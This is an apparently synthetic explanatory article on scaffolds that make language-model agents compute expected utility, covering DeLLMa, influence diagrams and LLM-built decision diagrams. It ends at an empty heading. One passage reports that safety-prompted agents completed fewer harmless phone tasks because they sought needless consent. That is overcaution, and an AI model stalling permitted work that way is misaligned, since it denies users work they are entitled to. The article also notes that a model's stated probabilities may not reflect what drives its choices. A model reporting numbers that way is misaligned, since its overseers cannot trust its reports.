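# Scaffolds that make language-model agents compute expected utility explicitly

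## What an expected-utility scaffold does and why one would build it

Expected utility is decision theory's standard measure for comparing options whose results are uncertain. For each option, one multiplies the probability of every possible outcome by a number for how good that outcome would be, then adds up the products. An expected-utility scaffold is software that makes an AI agent choose by this sum. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, supplies some or all of the numbers, and an explicit calculation picks the option with the highest total.

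*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) defines a language model as a random function that maps a text prompt to a probability distribution over possible replies, from which the system draws one. The same question can therefore get different answers on two runs. The definition doesn't include options or preferences, and if a model weighs a choice at all, it does so while producing text. A scaffold is the code and prompts around the model that break a task into steps and process the model's answers. An agent is a model in a scaffold that can turn some of those answers into actions, such as running a command or sending a message.

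### A server to patch

Suppose an agent looks after a company's server, and a security flaw has just been found in the server's software. The agent can patch now, with a loss of 10 from downtime, or wait for the weekend maintenance slot, which involves no loss from downtime but risks a break-in with a loss of 200. Patching and waiting are the *actions*. The *states* are the ways the world might be that affect how well an action turns out. Here, either attackers try the flaw before the weekend or they don't. The model reads the security notice and the server's logs and estimates the probability of an attack at 0.08. The *utilities* are the losses with a minus sign.

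| Action | Attack (0.08) | No attack (0.92) | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch now | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Wait | −200 | 0 | −16 |

Waiting costs 0.08 × 200 = 16 on average, patching costs 10 for certain, and so the agent patches. In general the expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × U(*a*, *s*),

with the sum running over the states *s*. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DeLLMa*, use the same sum and take the probabilities from a language model that has read the background documents. (Where the choice itself bears on the probabilities, P needs more care, because evidential and causal expected utility then use different ones.)

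The better choice changes at an attack probability of 0.05, where patching and waiting both have an expected cost of 10. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for two-option problems of this kind. Acting is best whenever the probability that action is needed is at least c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN), where c_FP is the cost of acting needlessly and c_FN is the cost of failing to act when one should have. Patching a server that nobody attacks wastes 10, and waiting when an attack comes loses 190 more than patching would have, so the threshold is 10 / (10 + 190) = 0.05.

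The probability estimate therefore needs to be accurate only near 0.05, since the agent does the same thing at 0.06 as at 0.6. If the model estimates 0.08 and the true probability is 0.04, the agent patches, for a utility of −10, when waiting had an expected utility of −8. The error lowers expected utility by 2. There is at least as much reason to doubt the utilities as the probability. If a loss of 200 would ruin the firm, a utility of −200 understates how bad the break-in is, and changing it to −400 would halve the threshold to 0.025.

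### Where the calculation happens

Designers use the model at different stages of this process. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026) sorts the work in operations research by whether the model formulates the problem, supplies its inputs, designs the solution method or makes the decision directly. For expected-utility scaffolds, three categories are enough.

In the simplest design, the model does the whole calculation in its own text. *UtilityMax Prompting* (Marom, 2026) provides a template in which the prompt defines each quantity that matters, gives the formula that combines them, and instructs the model to list candidate answers, estimate the quantities for each, compute the scores and return the best answer. Marom tested this on film recommendation, giving three commercial models the first 100 films a user had rated and having them pick ten from the next 50. A pick counted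 as correct if the film was both a comedy and a romance and the user had rated it at least 4 out of 5. Compared with a plain request, the formula raised the share of correct picks from 0.418 to 0.471 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 0.532 to 0.578 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.417 to 0.496 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The gain is real, but its cause is unclear. In the plain request, the user was in the mood for "comedy and romance movies", which could mean films of either genre. The formula multiplied the two genre probabilities, which meant that a film had to be both. A clearer statement of the goal might have worked as well without any expected values. Marom also warns that a model with poor probability estimates could do worse with the formula than with ordinary language. No outside program checks the model's work, so in the server case the model could calculate 16, compare it with 10 and still recommend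 waiting.

In the next design, the model supplies only numbers and ordinary code does the arithmetic. For example, the model returns 0.08, and a few lines of code multiply, compare the results and print "patch". DeLLMa is of this type, since its program computes the expected utilities outside the model.

In the most ambitious design, the model builds the whole decision problem and a solver, a general-purpose program for finding the best option, evaluates it. The usual format is an influence diagram, a graph of decisions, uncertain quantities and values. Shachter and Peot (1992), in *Decision Making Using Probabilistic Inference Methods*, illustrate it with the decision whether to take an umbrella to work. The weather and the decision both have arrows to satisfaction. The weather also has an arrow to the forecast, which has an arrow to the decision because one hears the forecast before leaving.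 A solver then works out the best choice for each possible forecast. Such solvers are well established. *An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence diagrams* (2026) describes recent methods that translate a diagram into a standard optimisation problem and solve it with off-the-shelf software.

Drawing an influence diagram has always taken an expert, and *LAMDA* gives that job to a language model. Its workflow prompts the model for the diagram's elements, checks them and has the model regenerate the faulty ones. On a set of typical decision problems, this led to better decisions than the same kind of model made alone or with step-by-step reasoning, though people are still supposed to review the diagram. *Automated Generation of MDPs Using Logic Programming and LLMs for Robotic Applications* (2025) uses a similar method for robots, in which the model writes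 the facts and possible actions and a program expands them into a complete map of states and transitions. The model also writes the reward functions, which determine what counts as success.

This last design leaves the model the most to decide, since a diagram can be wrong in ways that checking the arithmetic won't reveal. If the server problem included a threat report that predicted every attack, and the agent read it before deciding, the agent would patch only in the 8% of cases that need it, and its average loss would fall from 10 to 0.8. In the diagram, this change adds only one node and an arrow from it to the decision. If the model draws that arrow when no such report exists, the solver will solve the diagram correctly but return a policy that depends on information the agent doesn't have.

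Actual systems mix these designs. DeLLMa's model also lists the uncertain factors, for instance, which is already a piece of problem-building.

### Reasons for building one

The obvious reason to build such a scaffold is to get better choices. The cleanest evidence comes from *Bellman Language Models* (Vatsa and Eiers, 2026), which simulated a coding agent that has to choose its next move in each of 46 situations. Because the true probabilities were known, every way of choosing could be scored exactly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 estimated the probabilities from a one-page description, and a solver computed the best moves from those estimates. With these moves, the agent took 29.94 minutes per task, the same as with moves computed from the true probabilities. When Claude picked the moves itself, tasks took 32.96 minutes, and when an older model reasoned about each move first, they took 32.21.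 Claude had the information it needed but made poorer use of it than the solver did. However, the solver saved less than a tenth of the time, and the test was favorable to the scaffold because another run of Claude had written the simulated world, with a list of situations that held everything a good decision needed.

Results outside the simulation were more mixed. Vatsa and Eiers also built a controller for failed software tests at Mozilla that weighs the cost of rerunning a test against that of undoing the code change or calling in a developer. On the 169 failures with full data, it cost $14.16 per failure, while the rule "rerun once, then call a developer" cost $13.23, a difference within the noise. Their telephone-support agent improved from 31 to 102 solved cases out of 114 with the small open model Qwen3.8-27B, but it still solved 97 when they shuffled the order of the checks at random.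 Most of the gain therefore came from code that never skipped a check or stopped early, and little came from optimisation.

People also build these scaffolds to get a record they can audit. In *DecisionFlow*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) complain that language models tend to justify a decision only after producing it, and that the justification has little to do with the decision. A scaffold records the numbers. *LLM Driven Processes to Foster Explainable AI* (2025) presents pipelines that write out payoff tables and decision trees so that a reader can check each step.

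An experiment in *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (Sun, 2026) shows how much such a record helps with repairs. The task was to book meetings from incomplete requests. A model judged whether any required detail was missing, and a fixed rule then chose between booking and asking. The rule was a cut-off that used no utilities, but the division of labour was the same as in an expected-utility scaffold. With LLaMA 3 8B, the system failed in a quarter of the cases where one detail was missing. The logs showed that the model had correctly identified the meeting's length as missing and the rule had correctly chosen to ask, but the component that wrote the question produced one about something else, such as the starting time. Sun restricted that component to the missing details, and the success rate rose from 75% to 100%. If a single prompt had handled every step, Sun would have seen only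 a failed booking.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that a probability in a model's reply may be just more text, unconnected with whatever drives the model's decisions. Code that acts on the 0.08 removes part of this worry, because the 0.08 does determine the choice, but the record still doesn't show how the model arrived at that number.

A scaffold also gives an operator control over how the agent decides. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for leaving language models as they are, as predictors, and having a separate controller use expected utility to choose which model or tool to call and when to stop. The criterion is then explicit, and an operator can change it. If downtime becomes twice as expensive, the server's threshold rises from 0.05 to 0.10, so the agent now waits at the same estimate of 0.08. This change doesn't require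 querying the model again or retraining it.

Papamarkou and colleagues concede to their critics that agents that run on prompts alone do well on short, low-stakes tasks, and that there is little evidence that the lack of explicit probabilities limits them. They also concede that other methods, including reinforcement learning, reach good decisions without stating any beliefs. They reply that explicit control should matter more as tasks get longer and mistakes become more serious. This is plausible, but the paper supports it only with examples and does not measure it.

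### What "fixing the decision procedure" could mean

A designer who cares which decision theory an agent follows may also hope to fix the agent's decision procedure by having code compute the expected utility. Fixing the decision procedure can mean at least three things, and a scaffold may achieve one of them without the others.

An expected-utility scaffold can make the arithmetic reliable. Given 0.08, 200 and 10, the code will return "patch" on every run, however anyone words the request. Designs that hand the calculation to code or a solver achieve this completely. A model prompted to do the calculation in its own text can still make mistakes, although a strong model will seldom get one like this wrong.

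Building such a scaffold can also mean making sure the model supplies the right probability. The formula needs the probability, given the evidence, of an attack before the weekend if the agent waits. The model may instead give the probability of an attack this year, or a probability inflated because the possible loss is severe. Yamin and colleagues found this last error, called a belief shift, in small models of 2 to 12 billion parameters, whose stated probabilities changed when the researchers changed only the payoffs. For causal expected utility, the number must also be the chance that waiting *would* lead to a break-in, and the code cannot distinguish that number from any other between 0 and 1.

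Vatsa and Eiers's controller for handling Mozilla's failed tests shows how much inaccurate probabilities can cost. Undoing a harmless code change wastes an hour of a developer's time, while asking a developer to look takes 15 minutes, so undoing is better only if the probability of a real bug is above 0.75. In the 71 cases where the controller was confident enough to undo the change, 51, or 72%, had a real bug. Its arithmetic was correct, but its probabilities, which came largely from a statistical model, were slightly too high. Correcting the weight it gave to each piece of evidence reduced its cost from $16.18 to $14.16 per failure.

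Finally, it can mean controlling the agent's final action. Many scaffolds compute a recommendation and pass it back to the model, which then acts. Yamin and colleagues found that small models often state a probability and then choose an action that is wrong given that probability, a belief-action mismatch. In the telephone-support test, Vatsa and Eiers compared telling the model the best policy with having code carry it out. Qwen3.8-27B solved 69 of 114 cases with the list of checks in its prompt, 99 when the prompt also held the exact wording of every message, and 102 when code sent the messages wherever it could. The detailed prompt did almost as well as the code, though it still left every move to the model.

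Fixing the action also does not fix the reasoning behind it. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) distinguishes the choice, the expected utilities that should lead to it and the beliefs that should lead to those utilities, and notes that many beliefs lead to the same choice. "Patch" is the right answer for every probability above 0.05, so a run of correct answers is weak evidence that the model computed an expected utility. In a scaffold, the code does that computation, but whatever in the model would have produced the answer "wait" can still do so by making the probability estimate fall below 0.05, for example at 0.04.

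## DeLLMa, a complete scaffold step by step

DeLLMa is a good scaffold to follow from start to finish because its paper includes the prompts and several of the model's replies. Liu and colleagues presented it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The user supplies a goal, a list of options and background text, and a language model and a Python program together turn these into a recommendation. DeLLMa leaves acting on it to the user.

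One of the paper's problems concerns a California farmer with ten acres who must choose, in autumn 2021, between planting apples and avocados for the next year. The model reads a summary of a US Department of Agriculture market report, along with recent California figures. Apples yielded 19,000 pounds an acre at $0.244 a pound, or $4,636 an acre. Avocados yielded 2.87 tons an acre at $2,430 a ton, or $6,974 an acre. If avocado revenue stayed the same, apple revenue would have to rise by half to match it. The farmer asks for the most profit, but Liu and colleagues score the answer by price times yield in the next year, which leaves out costs and the years a young tree needs before it bears fruit.

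### From a market report to a set of scenarios

DeLLMa describes the uncertainty with a list of factors. The apple and avocado problem has six: the climate, supply-chain disruptions, and the change in price and in yield for each fruit. The forecasting prompt lists these factors, and the model adds three possible values for each, such as "continued drought", "mild improvement" and "significant improvement" for the climate. A state is one value for every factor, so there are 3⁶ = 729 states. A problem with all seven of the study's fruits has 16 factors and about 43 million states, too many to rate one at a time.

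The model therefore rates the values of each factor separately, choosing among six phrases that run from "very likely" to "very unlikely". The program turns each phrase into a score and divides by the total for that factor. In their conference slides, Liu and colleagues give "very likely" a 6 and "very unlikely" a 1. If the phrases in between score 5, 4, 3 and 2, GPT-4's forecast for the farm becomes:

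| Factor | Values and GPT-4's phrases | Probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Climate | continued drought (very likely), mild improvement (somewhat likely), significant improvement (unlikely) | 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 |
| Supply chain | minor disruptions (somewhat likely), moderate (likely), severe (somewhat unlikely) | 0.33, 0.42, 0.25 |
| Apple price | up (somewhat likely), unchanged (likely), down (somewhat unlikely) | 0.33, 0.42, 0.25 |
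| Apple yield | up (somewhat unlikely), unchanged (likely), down (somewhat likely) | 0.25, 0.42, 0.33 |
| Avocado price | up (likely), unchanged (somewhat likely), down (unlikely) | 0.45, 0.36, 0.18 |
| Avocado yield | up (unlikely), unchanged (somewhat likely), down (likely) | 0.18, 0.36, 0.45 |

The program calculates a state's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its factor values, as if the factors were independent. One state in the paper has continued drought, minor disruptions, no change in apple price or yield, and a higher price and lower yield for avocados. Its probability is 0.50 × 0.33 × 0.42 × 0.42 × 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.006. Another state combines a significant improvement in the climate with falling yields for both fruits, and the independence assumption probably makes that combination too common.

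The conversion also pulls the probabilities closer together. A drought labeled "very likely" gets a probability of only 0.50. With three values per factor, no choice of phrases can give a value a probability above 6/(6 + 1 + 1) = 0.75 or below 1/(1 + 6 + 6) = 0.08, so the scaffold cannot represent a near-certain drought.

The program then draws 64 states at random according to these probabilities and pairs each state with both fruits, which makes 128 scenarios. Because both fruits face the same 64 states, neither gets better weather by chance. The forecast is also the same whichever fruit the farmer plants, which is reasonable because ten acres are too few to affect the market.

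### From rankings to a choice

The farmer's utility is price times yield, but the program can't compute it because a state specifies that a price goes up but not by how much. DeLLMa has the model rank the scenarios instead. The program shuffles the 128 scenarios and sends them in batches of 32, repeating 8 from each batch in the next to connect the rankings. In the printed reply for this problem, GPT-4 ranked scenario 18 first. In that scenario, the farmer plants avocados, the drought continues, disruptions are moderate, and avocado price and yield both rise.

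A full ranking of 32 scenarios contains 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 pairwise comparisons. The DeLLMa-Pairs version uses all of them. DeLLMa-Top1 uses only the 31 between the top-ranked scenario and each of the others, in case the model can pick the best scenario but orders the poor ones roughly at random.

From these comparisons the program fits a Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for turning wins and losses into scores. It gives every scenario *i* a score *u*ᵢ so that

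P(*i* ranks above *j*) = exp(*u*ᵢ) / (exp(*u*ᵢ) + exp(*u*ⱼ)).

A scenario that scores 1 point higher than another should thus win about 73% of their comparisons. DeLLMa uses these scores as utilities, although they reflect how often one scenario beats another, not how many dollars separate them.

Finally, DeLLMa averages each fruit's scores over the sampled states. As an invented example, suppose there were only three sampled states, with scores of 2.1, 0.4 and −1.0 for avocados and 0.3, −0.6 and −1.2 for apples. The averages are 0.5 and −0.5, so DeLLMa recommends avocados. The scores aren't weighted by probability in this step because likely states already turn up more often in the sample.

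In practice, the ranking can also reflect probability, because the prompt shows the model its own earlier forecast. A utility should depend on how good an outcome is, not on how likely it is. But when GPT-4 compared apples with grapefruit, it justified its top scenario partly by saying that continued drought was "very likely" and moderate disruptions "likely". A probable scenario then counts twice, because it appears often in the sample and also ranks higher. In the worst case, odds of three to one for continued drought over a significant improvement would act like nine to one. The code can't detect this because it receives only the ranking from the model.

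### The crop and stock experiments

Liu and colleagues built 120 crop problems from seven fruits: apple, avocado, grape, grapefruit, lemon, peach and pear. An answer was correct if the chosen fruit had the highest price times yield in 2022. Another 120 problems used seven investments: AMD, Disney, GameStop, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SPY, a fund that tracks the American stock market. The model received two years of monthly prices and had to name the investment that would gain most in December 2023.

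The main comparison used the same model throughout, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023. One baseline asked it directly, and another took a majority vote over several direct answers. The third was a chain of three prompts that asked for the unknown factors, then for their likelihood, then for a decision. Chen and colleagues, who took DeLLMa's GPT-4 results from the original study, list these accuracies:

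| Method, with GPT-4 | Crops | Stocks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct question | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| Majority vote | 27.5% | 25.8% |
| Chain of three prompts | 38.3% | 23.3% |
| DeLLMa-Pairs | 70.0% | 61.7% |
| DeLLMa-Top1 | 66.7% | 62.5% |

The chain of prompts is the most informative baseline because it also had GPT-4 list factors and judge their likelihood before deciding. It lacked DeLLMa's concrete scenarios, rankings and code. It also used much less computation. For a choice among four fruits, the chain took 3 calls and about 1,900 words of prompts in total, while DeLLMa with 64 states took 10 calls and about 20,600 words.

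Liu and colleagues also compared DeLLMa with o1-preview, a 2024 model from OpenAI that reasons at length before it answers. At its best settings, DeLLMa scored 73.3% on crops, against 33.3% for o1-preview, and 64.2% on stocks, against 35.0%. The costs were similar, at $0.09 to $0.37 per problem for DeLLMa and $0.21 for o1-preview. But they gave o1-preview only the direct question and did not run it inside DeLLMa, so the results compare GPT-4 with the scaffold to a different model without it.

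To check the rankings, the researchers compared pairs of scenarios themselves, without seeing the models' answers. GPT-4 agreed with the human choice 70.4% of the time, Gemini 1.5 69.6% and Claude 3 65.3%. Two humans agreed with each other 77.5% of the time, and the paper calls the models' agreement on par with that. These results suggest that the models judge scenarios much as DeLLMa's designers do, but no farmer took part, and nobody checked the judgments against money earned.

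### One year of fruit, one month of stocks

The 120 crop problems are all the possible menus of two or more fruits from the same seven, in the same year. A method that prefers one fruit to another will repeat that preference across menus, so it will be right about the pair every time or wrong every time. The year's best fruit is on 63 of the 120 menus. A method that chose this fruit whenever possible and guessed otherwise would score 68.6% on average, while pure guessing would score 30.4%. DeLLMa's best stock result, 64.2%, is lower than the score one would get from knowing only the best stock of December 2023.

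A small mistake in ranking the fruits can also lower the score a lot. A method that ranked all seven fruits correctly except for swapping the best two would fail on the 32 menus that contain both. It would score 88 out of 120, or 73.3%, the same as DeLLMa's headline result. The breakdown by menu size that Chen and colleagues give for DeLLMa-Pairs looks fairly similar to this case. DeLLMa-Pairs was right on 19 of the 21 two-fruit menus but only 1 of the 7 six-fruit menus, and it missed the full menu. The method with the swap would get 20 of the two-fruit menus and 2 of the six-fruit menus right, and would also miss the full menu. DeLLMa may therefore have had a nearly correct order with one error near the top. In that case its forecast was better than 73.3% suggests, but the 120 results are much weaker evidence than 120 independent ones would be.

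The same effect works against the baselines. Asked directly, GPT-4 was wrong on all 29 menus with five or more fruits, where guessing would have been right five or six times. It evidently kept choosing a fruit that did badly in 2022. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B, a far smaller model, scored 58.3% on the same direct question and was right on 6 of the 7 six-fruit menus and on the full menu. Qwen2.5-7B probably scored higher because it happened to favour a fruit that did well, not because it gives better farming advice.

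A single year also can't separate good decisions from lucky ones, because the bet with the highest expected utility, given what one knows beforehand, can still lose. For the crops, the 2022 prices and yields could also have been in the training data of models released in late 2023 or 2024. Liu and colleagues took care to prevent such leakage in the stock problems by having the model predict a month after its release.

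The paper prints three problems that DeLLMa solved and direct prompting did not, but they support DeLLMa less than one might hope. In one, GPT-4, when asked directly, chose grapes over avocados because of their higher yield per acre. Multiplying the figures in its prompt gives $6,283 an acre for grapes and $6,974 for avocados, so finding the right answer required no forecast. The study doesn't include the obvious baseline of choosing by last year's revenue.

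In another of the three, GPT-4 multiplied correctly enough and chose grapefruit, at about $11,100 an acre, over apples at $4,636, but apples turned out to earn more. DeLLMa chose apples, but in the scenario that GPT-4 ranked highest, the price of apples rose while both the price and the yield of grapefruit rose. Apple revenue would have had to more than double just to match the previous year's grapefruit revenue, so that ranking is hard to reconcile with the goal of earning the most money. DeLLMa's record is useful here because it lets a reader see the weak step even though the final answer was correct.

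### What the probabilities contributed

Liu and colleagues tested whether the forecasts mattered by keeping the factors and values but making every value of a factor equally likely. They also tried removing a factor at random and adding irrelevant or redundant ones. These runs used 16 states per fruit instead of 64, so the starting accuracies are lower.

| Forecast used on the crop problems | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | Gemini 1.5 |
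| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model's own | 60.0% | 40.8% | 47.5% |
| All values equally likely | 58.3% | 32.5% | 45.8% |
| One factor removed | 55.0% | 34.2% | 42.5% |
| Unhelpful factors added | 56.7% | 35.8% | 45.8% |

For GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, discarding the probabilities lowered the score by two problems out of 120. The paper interprets this as robustness to poor forecasts, which is correct, but it also means that the probabilities hardly affected which fruit was chosen. The choice seems to have depended mainly on the rankings.

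The flat conversion from phrases to numbers explains some of this, because it kept the forecasts close to uniform. Liu and colleagues also measured the forecasts' quality. They labelled what actually happened to each factor and computed the negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability given to the value that came true. Lower scores are better. GPT-4 scored 1.11, Gemini 1.5 scored 1.09 and Claude 3 scored 1.20. If each factor had three values, giving each a probability of one third would score ln 3, or about 1.10, so by this measure GPT-4's forecasts were no more informative than uniform ones.

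The paper also reports that the forecasts were well calibrated, meaning that values given a probability of 0.4, for example, came true about 40% of the time. For GPT-4, the average gap between probability and frequency was 0.062. But a forecaster that gave each of the three possible values a probability of one third would be perfectly calibrated, because exactly one of them comes true. Calibration is useful, but it doesn't show that a forecast can tell a good year for avocados from a bad one.

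There are two reasons for caution. First, Claude 3 solved ten fewer problems when uniform probabilities replaced its own, even though its own forecasts were less accurate than uniform ones. This is hard to explain except as noise or a side effect of the sampling. Second, the paper doesn't specify whether the ranking prompt still displayed the model's original phrases in the uniform runs. If it did, GPT-4 could still have used its forecast while ranking, and the test removed the probabilities only from the part of the scaffold that the code controls.

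Either way, the formula influenced GPT-4's choice less than the algorithm suggests. Averaging rankings over nearly uniform states is close to asking the model many times, under different conditions, which fruit it would rather have planted, then counting the votes. That may well be a good way to question a model. Accuracy rose as the researchers sampled more states and increased the overlap between batches, and DeLLMa-Pairs did better on crops than DeLLMa-Top1, so the lower parts of the rankings held some information. (DeLLMa-Top1 did better on stocks, which Liu and colleagues attribute to made-up rankings, but by the figures above the difference was one problem.) The gain could come from asking better questions, and the experiments don't isolate what the expected-utility calculation added.

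### Later models

All of these results come from models released in 2023 and 2024. In the only published re-run on a model newer than the original study's GPT-4, DeLLMa mostly failed to beat asking the model directly. Chen and colleagues ran it on GPT-4o, a 2024 model that answers without extended reasoning, as a baseline for their own scaffold, DecisionFlow. On crops, GPT-4o scored about 50% when asked directly, 44.2% with DeLLMa-Top1 and 27.5% with DeLLMa-Pairs. On stocks, it scored 26.7% when asked directly and 34.2% with DeLLMa-Pairs, while DeLLMa-Top1 was no better than asking directly.

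Chen and colleagues, who ran this test, have a rival method, DecisionFlow, and their tables disagree about some GPT-4o baselines: the accuracy of step-by-step reasoning on crops is 56.7% in one and 31.7% in another. DecisionFlow scores the attributes of each option and keeps only the most important. Its accuracy on these menus depends heavily on how many it keeps: with GPT-4o on crops, it got 76.7% with three attributes per fruit, 52.5% with two and 59.2% with no selection. Because one setting can change the score by 24 points, the test doesn't establish which scaffold is better. Still, DeLLMa's large gain with GPT-4 did not recur with the next model in the same family, which is a reason not to expect it with others.

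There seems to be no published test of DeLLMa on a current reasoning model. Such models may behave quite differently from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are conversational models. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that reasoning and conversational models form two distinct groups when making risky choices, and that training in mathematical reasoning appears to be a main cause of the split. A scaffold may also have less to correct. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had models decide which contracts to take on, and their choices roughly maximised expected utility, given their own stated chances of success. However, the study fitted a separate utility function to each model, which makes that standard easier to meet.

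Rerunning the old problems would tell us little, because current models may have learned the fruit prices of 2022 and the share prices of December 2023 in training. A fair test needs outcomes from after a model's training, and from many seasons or months instead of one. Testing agents that act repeatedly would also require extending DeLLMa. Liu and colleagues limit the method to a single choice among a few options, and *PlanU* (2025), which proposes a planning method for uncertain environments, points out that DeLLMa does not use feedback from the environment. If a farmer lost money on avocados in the first year, DeLLMa would not take that into account in the second unless someone added it to the background text.

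## Setting out the options, the unknowns and the links between them

DeLLMa's user supplies the options, and the model adds only the uncertain factors. An agent at work often starts with less, perhaps a one-line request to deal with a flaw that a scan found in the server. Before anyone can estimate a probability, the model has to turn such a text into a decision problem. It has to choose which actions to compare, which unknowns to include, which of these depend on which others, and how many later decisions to plan for. A solver takes all of this as given. (In Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about an agent whose choice someone has already predicted, the way one divides the world into states can settle the answer by itself.)

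### Reading and solving an influence diagram

In an influence diagram, the meaning of an arrow depends on where it ends. *Solving Limited-Memory Influence Diagrams Using Branch-and-Bound Search* (2013) explains that an arrow from a quantity into a decision means that the agent knows the quantity when it decides, and an arrow from a quantity into a utility means that the utility depends on the quantity. An arrow into an unknown means that the unknown's probabilities may depend on whatever the arrow comes from.

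Take an invented medical case. A patient has an infection with probability 0.2. A doctor can order a test, and can then prescribe a drug or not. The diagram has five nodes:

| Node | Kind | Arrows come from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infection | unknown | nothing |
| Test or not | decision | nothing |
| Result | unknown | infection, test or not |
| Treat or not | decision | test or not, result |
| Value | utility | infection, treat or not, test or not |

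The doctor sees only the test result, so no arrow runs from the infection to the treatment decision. Suppose the value is 100 for a healthy patient without the drug, 90 for a healthy patient who takes it and has side effects, 80 for an infected patient who is treated and 30 for one who is not. The test is right 90% of the time, whether or not the patient is infected, and using it lowers the value by 2 points.

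A solver starts with the last decision and works backwards. Of 100 patients, 18 are infected and test positive, 8 are healthy and test positive, 2 are infected and test negative, and 72 are healthy and test negative. This gives the expected utility of treating in each situation, before subtracting the cost of the test:

| What the doctor knows | Treat | Don't treat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No test | 88.0 | 86.0 |
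| Positive result | 83.1 | 51.5 |
| Negative result | 89.7 | 98.1 |

The best rule after testing is to treat only the patients with a positive result. This is worth 0.26 × 83.1 + 0.74 × 98.1 = 94.2, or 92.2 after subtracting 2 for the test. Without a test, the best option is to treat everyone, which is worth 88. The solver's answer is therefore to test first, with a rule for what to do after each result.

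Shachter and Peot show that a program that only answers questions about probabilities can do the same job. They rescale the utilities to run from 0 to 1 and treat each as the probability of an invented event, "success". They then assign treatment by a coin toss and ask which choice is more probable given success. For a patient with a positive result, the rescaled utilities are 0.76 with treatment and 0.31 without, so the probability of treatment given success is 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.31), or 71%. The more probable choice is always the one with the higher expected utility.

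### Which arrows to draw

Leaving an arrow out is a stronger claim than putting one in, because a missing arrow means that one unknown doesn't directly depend on the other, while an arrow means only that it *may*. *Theory-Based Inductive Learning* points out that adding an arrow therefore doesn't change what the diagram means. The arrows still mustn't form a loop.

Suppose the doctor's laboratory runs the test twice on the same blood sample, and anything that causes an error in the first result causes the same error in the second. If the model draws an arrow from the infection to each result but none between the results, the solver will treat them as independent evidence. After two positives it will calculate a 95% probability of infection, but the correct figure is still 69% because the second result adds no information. If an operation is worth its risk only above 80%, the solver will wrongly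 recommend it.

Each arrow adds numbers that someone has to estimate, which makes it hard to solve the problem by drawing every arrow that might matter. In *Human AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support* (2026), a language model fills in the probabilities for a network whose structure the system already has. The paper's health-services example needs 99 probabilities for 8 variables. Even 8 yes-or-no variables would need 255 if each could depend on all the earlier ones. A model that draws a diagram therefore has to judge which arrows it can safely leave out.

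It is unclear how well models judge these links. *Can LLMs Assist Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Causal Modeling?* (2025) found that networks from language models had lower entropy than those from experts or statistical methods, meaning their probabilities were concentrated on fewer outcomes. The paper describes this as higher confidence and precision, but it could equally be overconfidence, and the paper lists hallucinated dependencies among the limitations.

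### Having a model build the diagram

Programs could build decision diagrams long before language models existed. Egar and Musen (1993), in *Graph-Grammar Assistance for Automated Generation of Influence Diagrams*, describe Gramarye, a program that took an unordered list of medical terms and connected them using 14 fixed rules. It covered about 5,000 findings and 850 diseases, and each type of term had its usual place in the diagram. The user therefore had to classify terms instead of considering every possible arrow between them. A diagram with 20 nodes has 190 possible arrows even when the order of the nodes is fixed. The rules guaranteed that the diagram had no loops, exactly one overall utility, and a path from every node to that utility, but they did not guarantee that it was medically correct. Egar and Musen concede that the rules treated all findings as independent once the disease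 was known, an assumption that is "often unwarranted". The doctor's solver made the same mistake with the blood sample.

Using a language model removes the limit on vocabulary but also the guarantees, so current systems check the diagram afterwards. *LAMDA*, published in the journal *Decision Analysis*, is the closest to a general tool. On a new dataset of typical decision problems under risk, its cycle of prompting, checking and regenerating identified the key factors and relationships and improved the decisions. This is good evidence that a model can extract a diagram from a text, but weaker evidence about framing, because finding the factors that a problem statement mentions is easier than noticing what it omits.

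*LAMDA*'s designers also applied it to discussions among groups of disease-control experts about a hypothetical pandemic. A conference abstract on the web page *Talks and presentations* describes an extension of the workflow that combines opinions from several sources. Transcripts of expert discussions are much closer than textbook problems to what an agent would receive. However, because the pandemic was hypothetical, nobody can compare the resulting decisions with real outcomes. A diagram that merges several experts' opinions may also be one that none of them would accept.

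Other systems have the model write the diagram as code. In *A Hybrid Architecture for Options Wheel Strategy Decisions* (2025), GPT-4 writes a network for an options-trading decision and a program parses the reply. If the reply isn't in the expected format, the program searches the text for patterns that look like parts of a network. That keeps the system running, but the program could drop an arrow that the patterns miss without reporting an error.

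Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, give the model functions for adding nodes and arrows to a diagram, and one that checks it for loops and disconnected parts. The agent can revise the diagram after each action. The scaffold puts the names and descriptions of the nodes and arrows at the start of the prompt as text, and the model then chooses what to do without a solver evaluating the diagram.

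They tested this on 4,050 cases in which an agent faces harmful code. With GPT-4o, the agent refused 46.9% of the time, against 30.8% with a prompt that only stressed safety, and the harmful code achieved its effect in 41.8% of cases instead of 54.2%. So writing down the structure can change what an agent does even when nobody computes an expected utility, though the extra deliberation may account for some of the gain. But agents based on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also completed up to 14% fewer harmless phone tasks, mainly because they asked for consent before reading text messages.

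All of these checks on form would accept a diagram that included a nonexistent threat report, as long as its arrows formed no loop. *IDEA* (2026) includes a check on content. One of its prompts has the model compare a condition from the scenario with the current list of factors and identify the aspects of the condition that the list doesn't cover. In the printed example, the list covers budget limits, and the model suggests adding growth in demand for cloud services. This check should catch factors that the text mentions but the first draft left out, though it will probably still miss factors that the text doesn't mention.

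### Tables and trees of criteria

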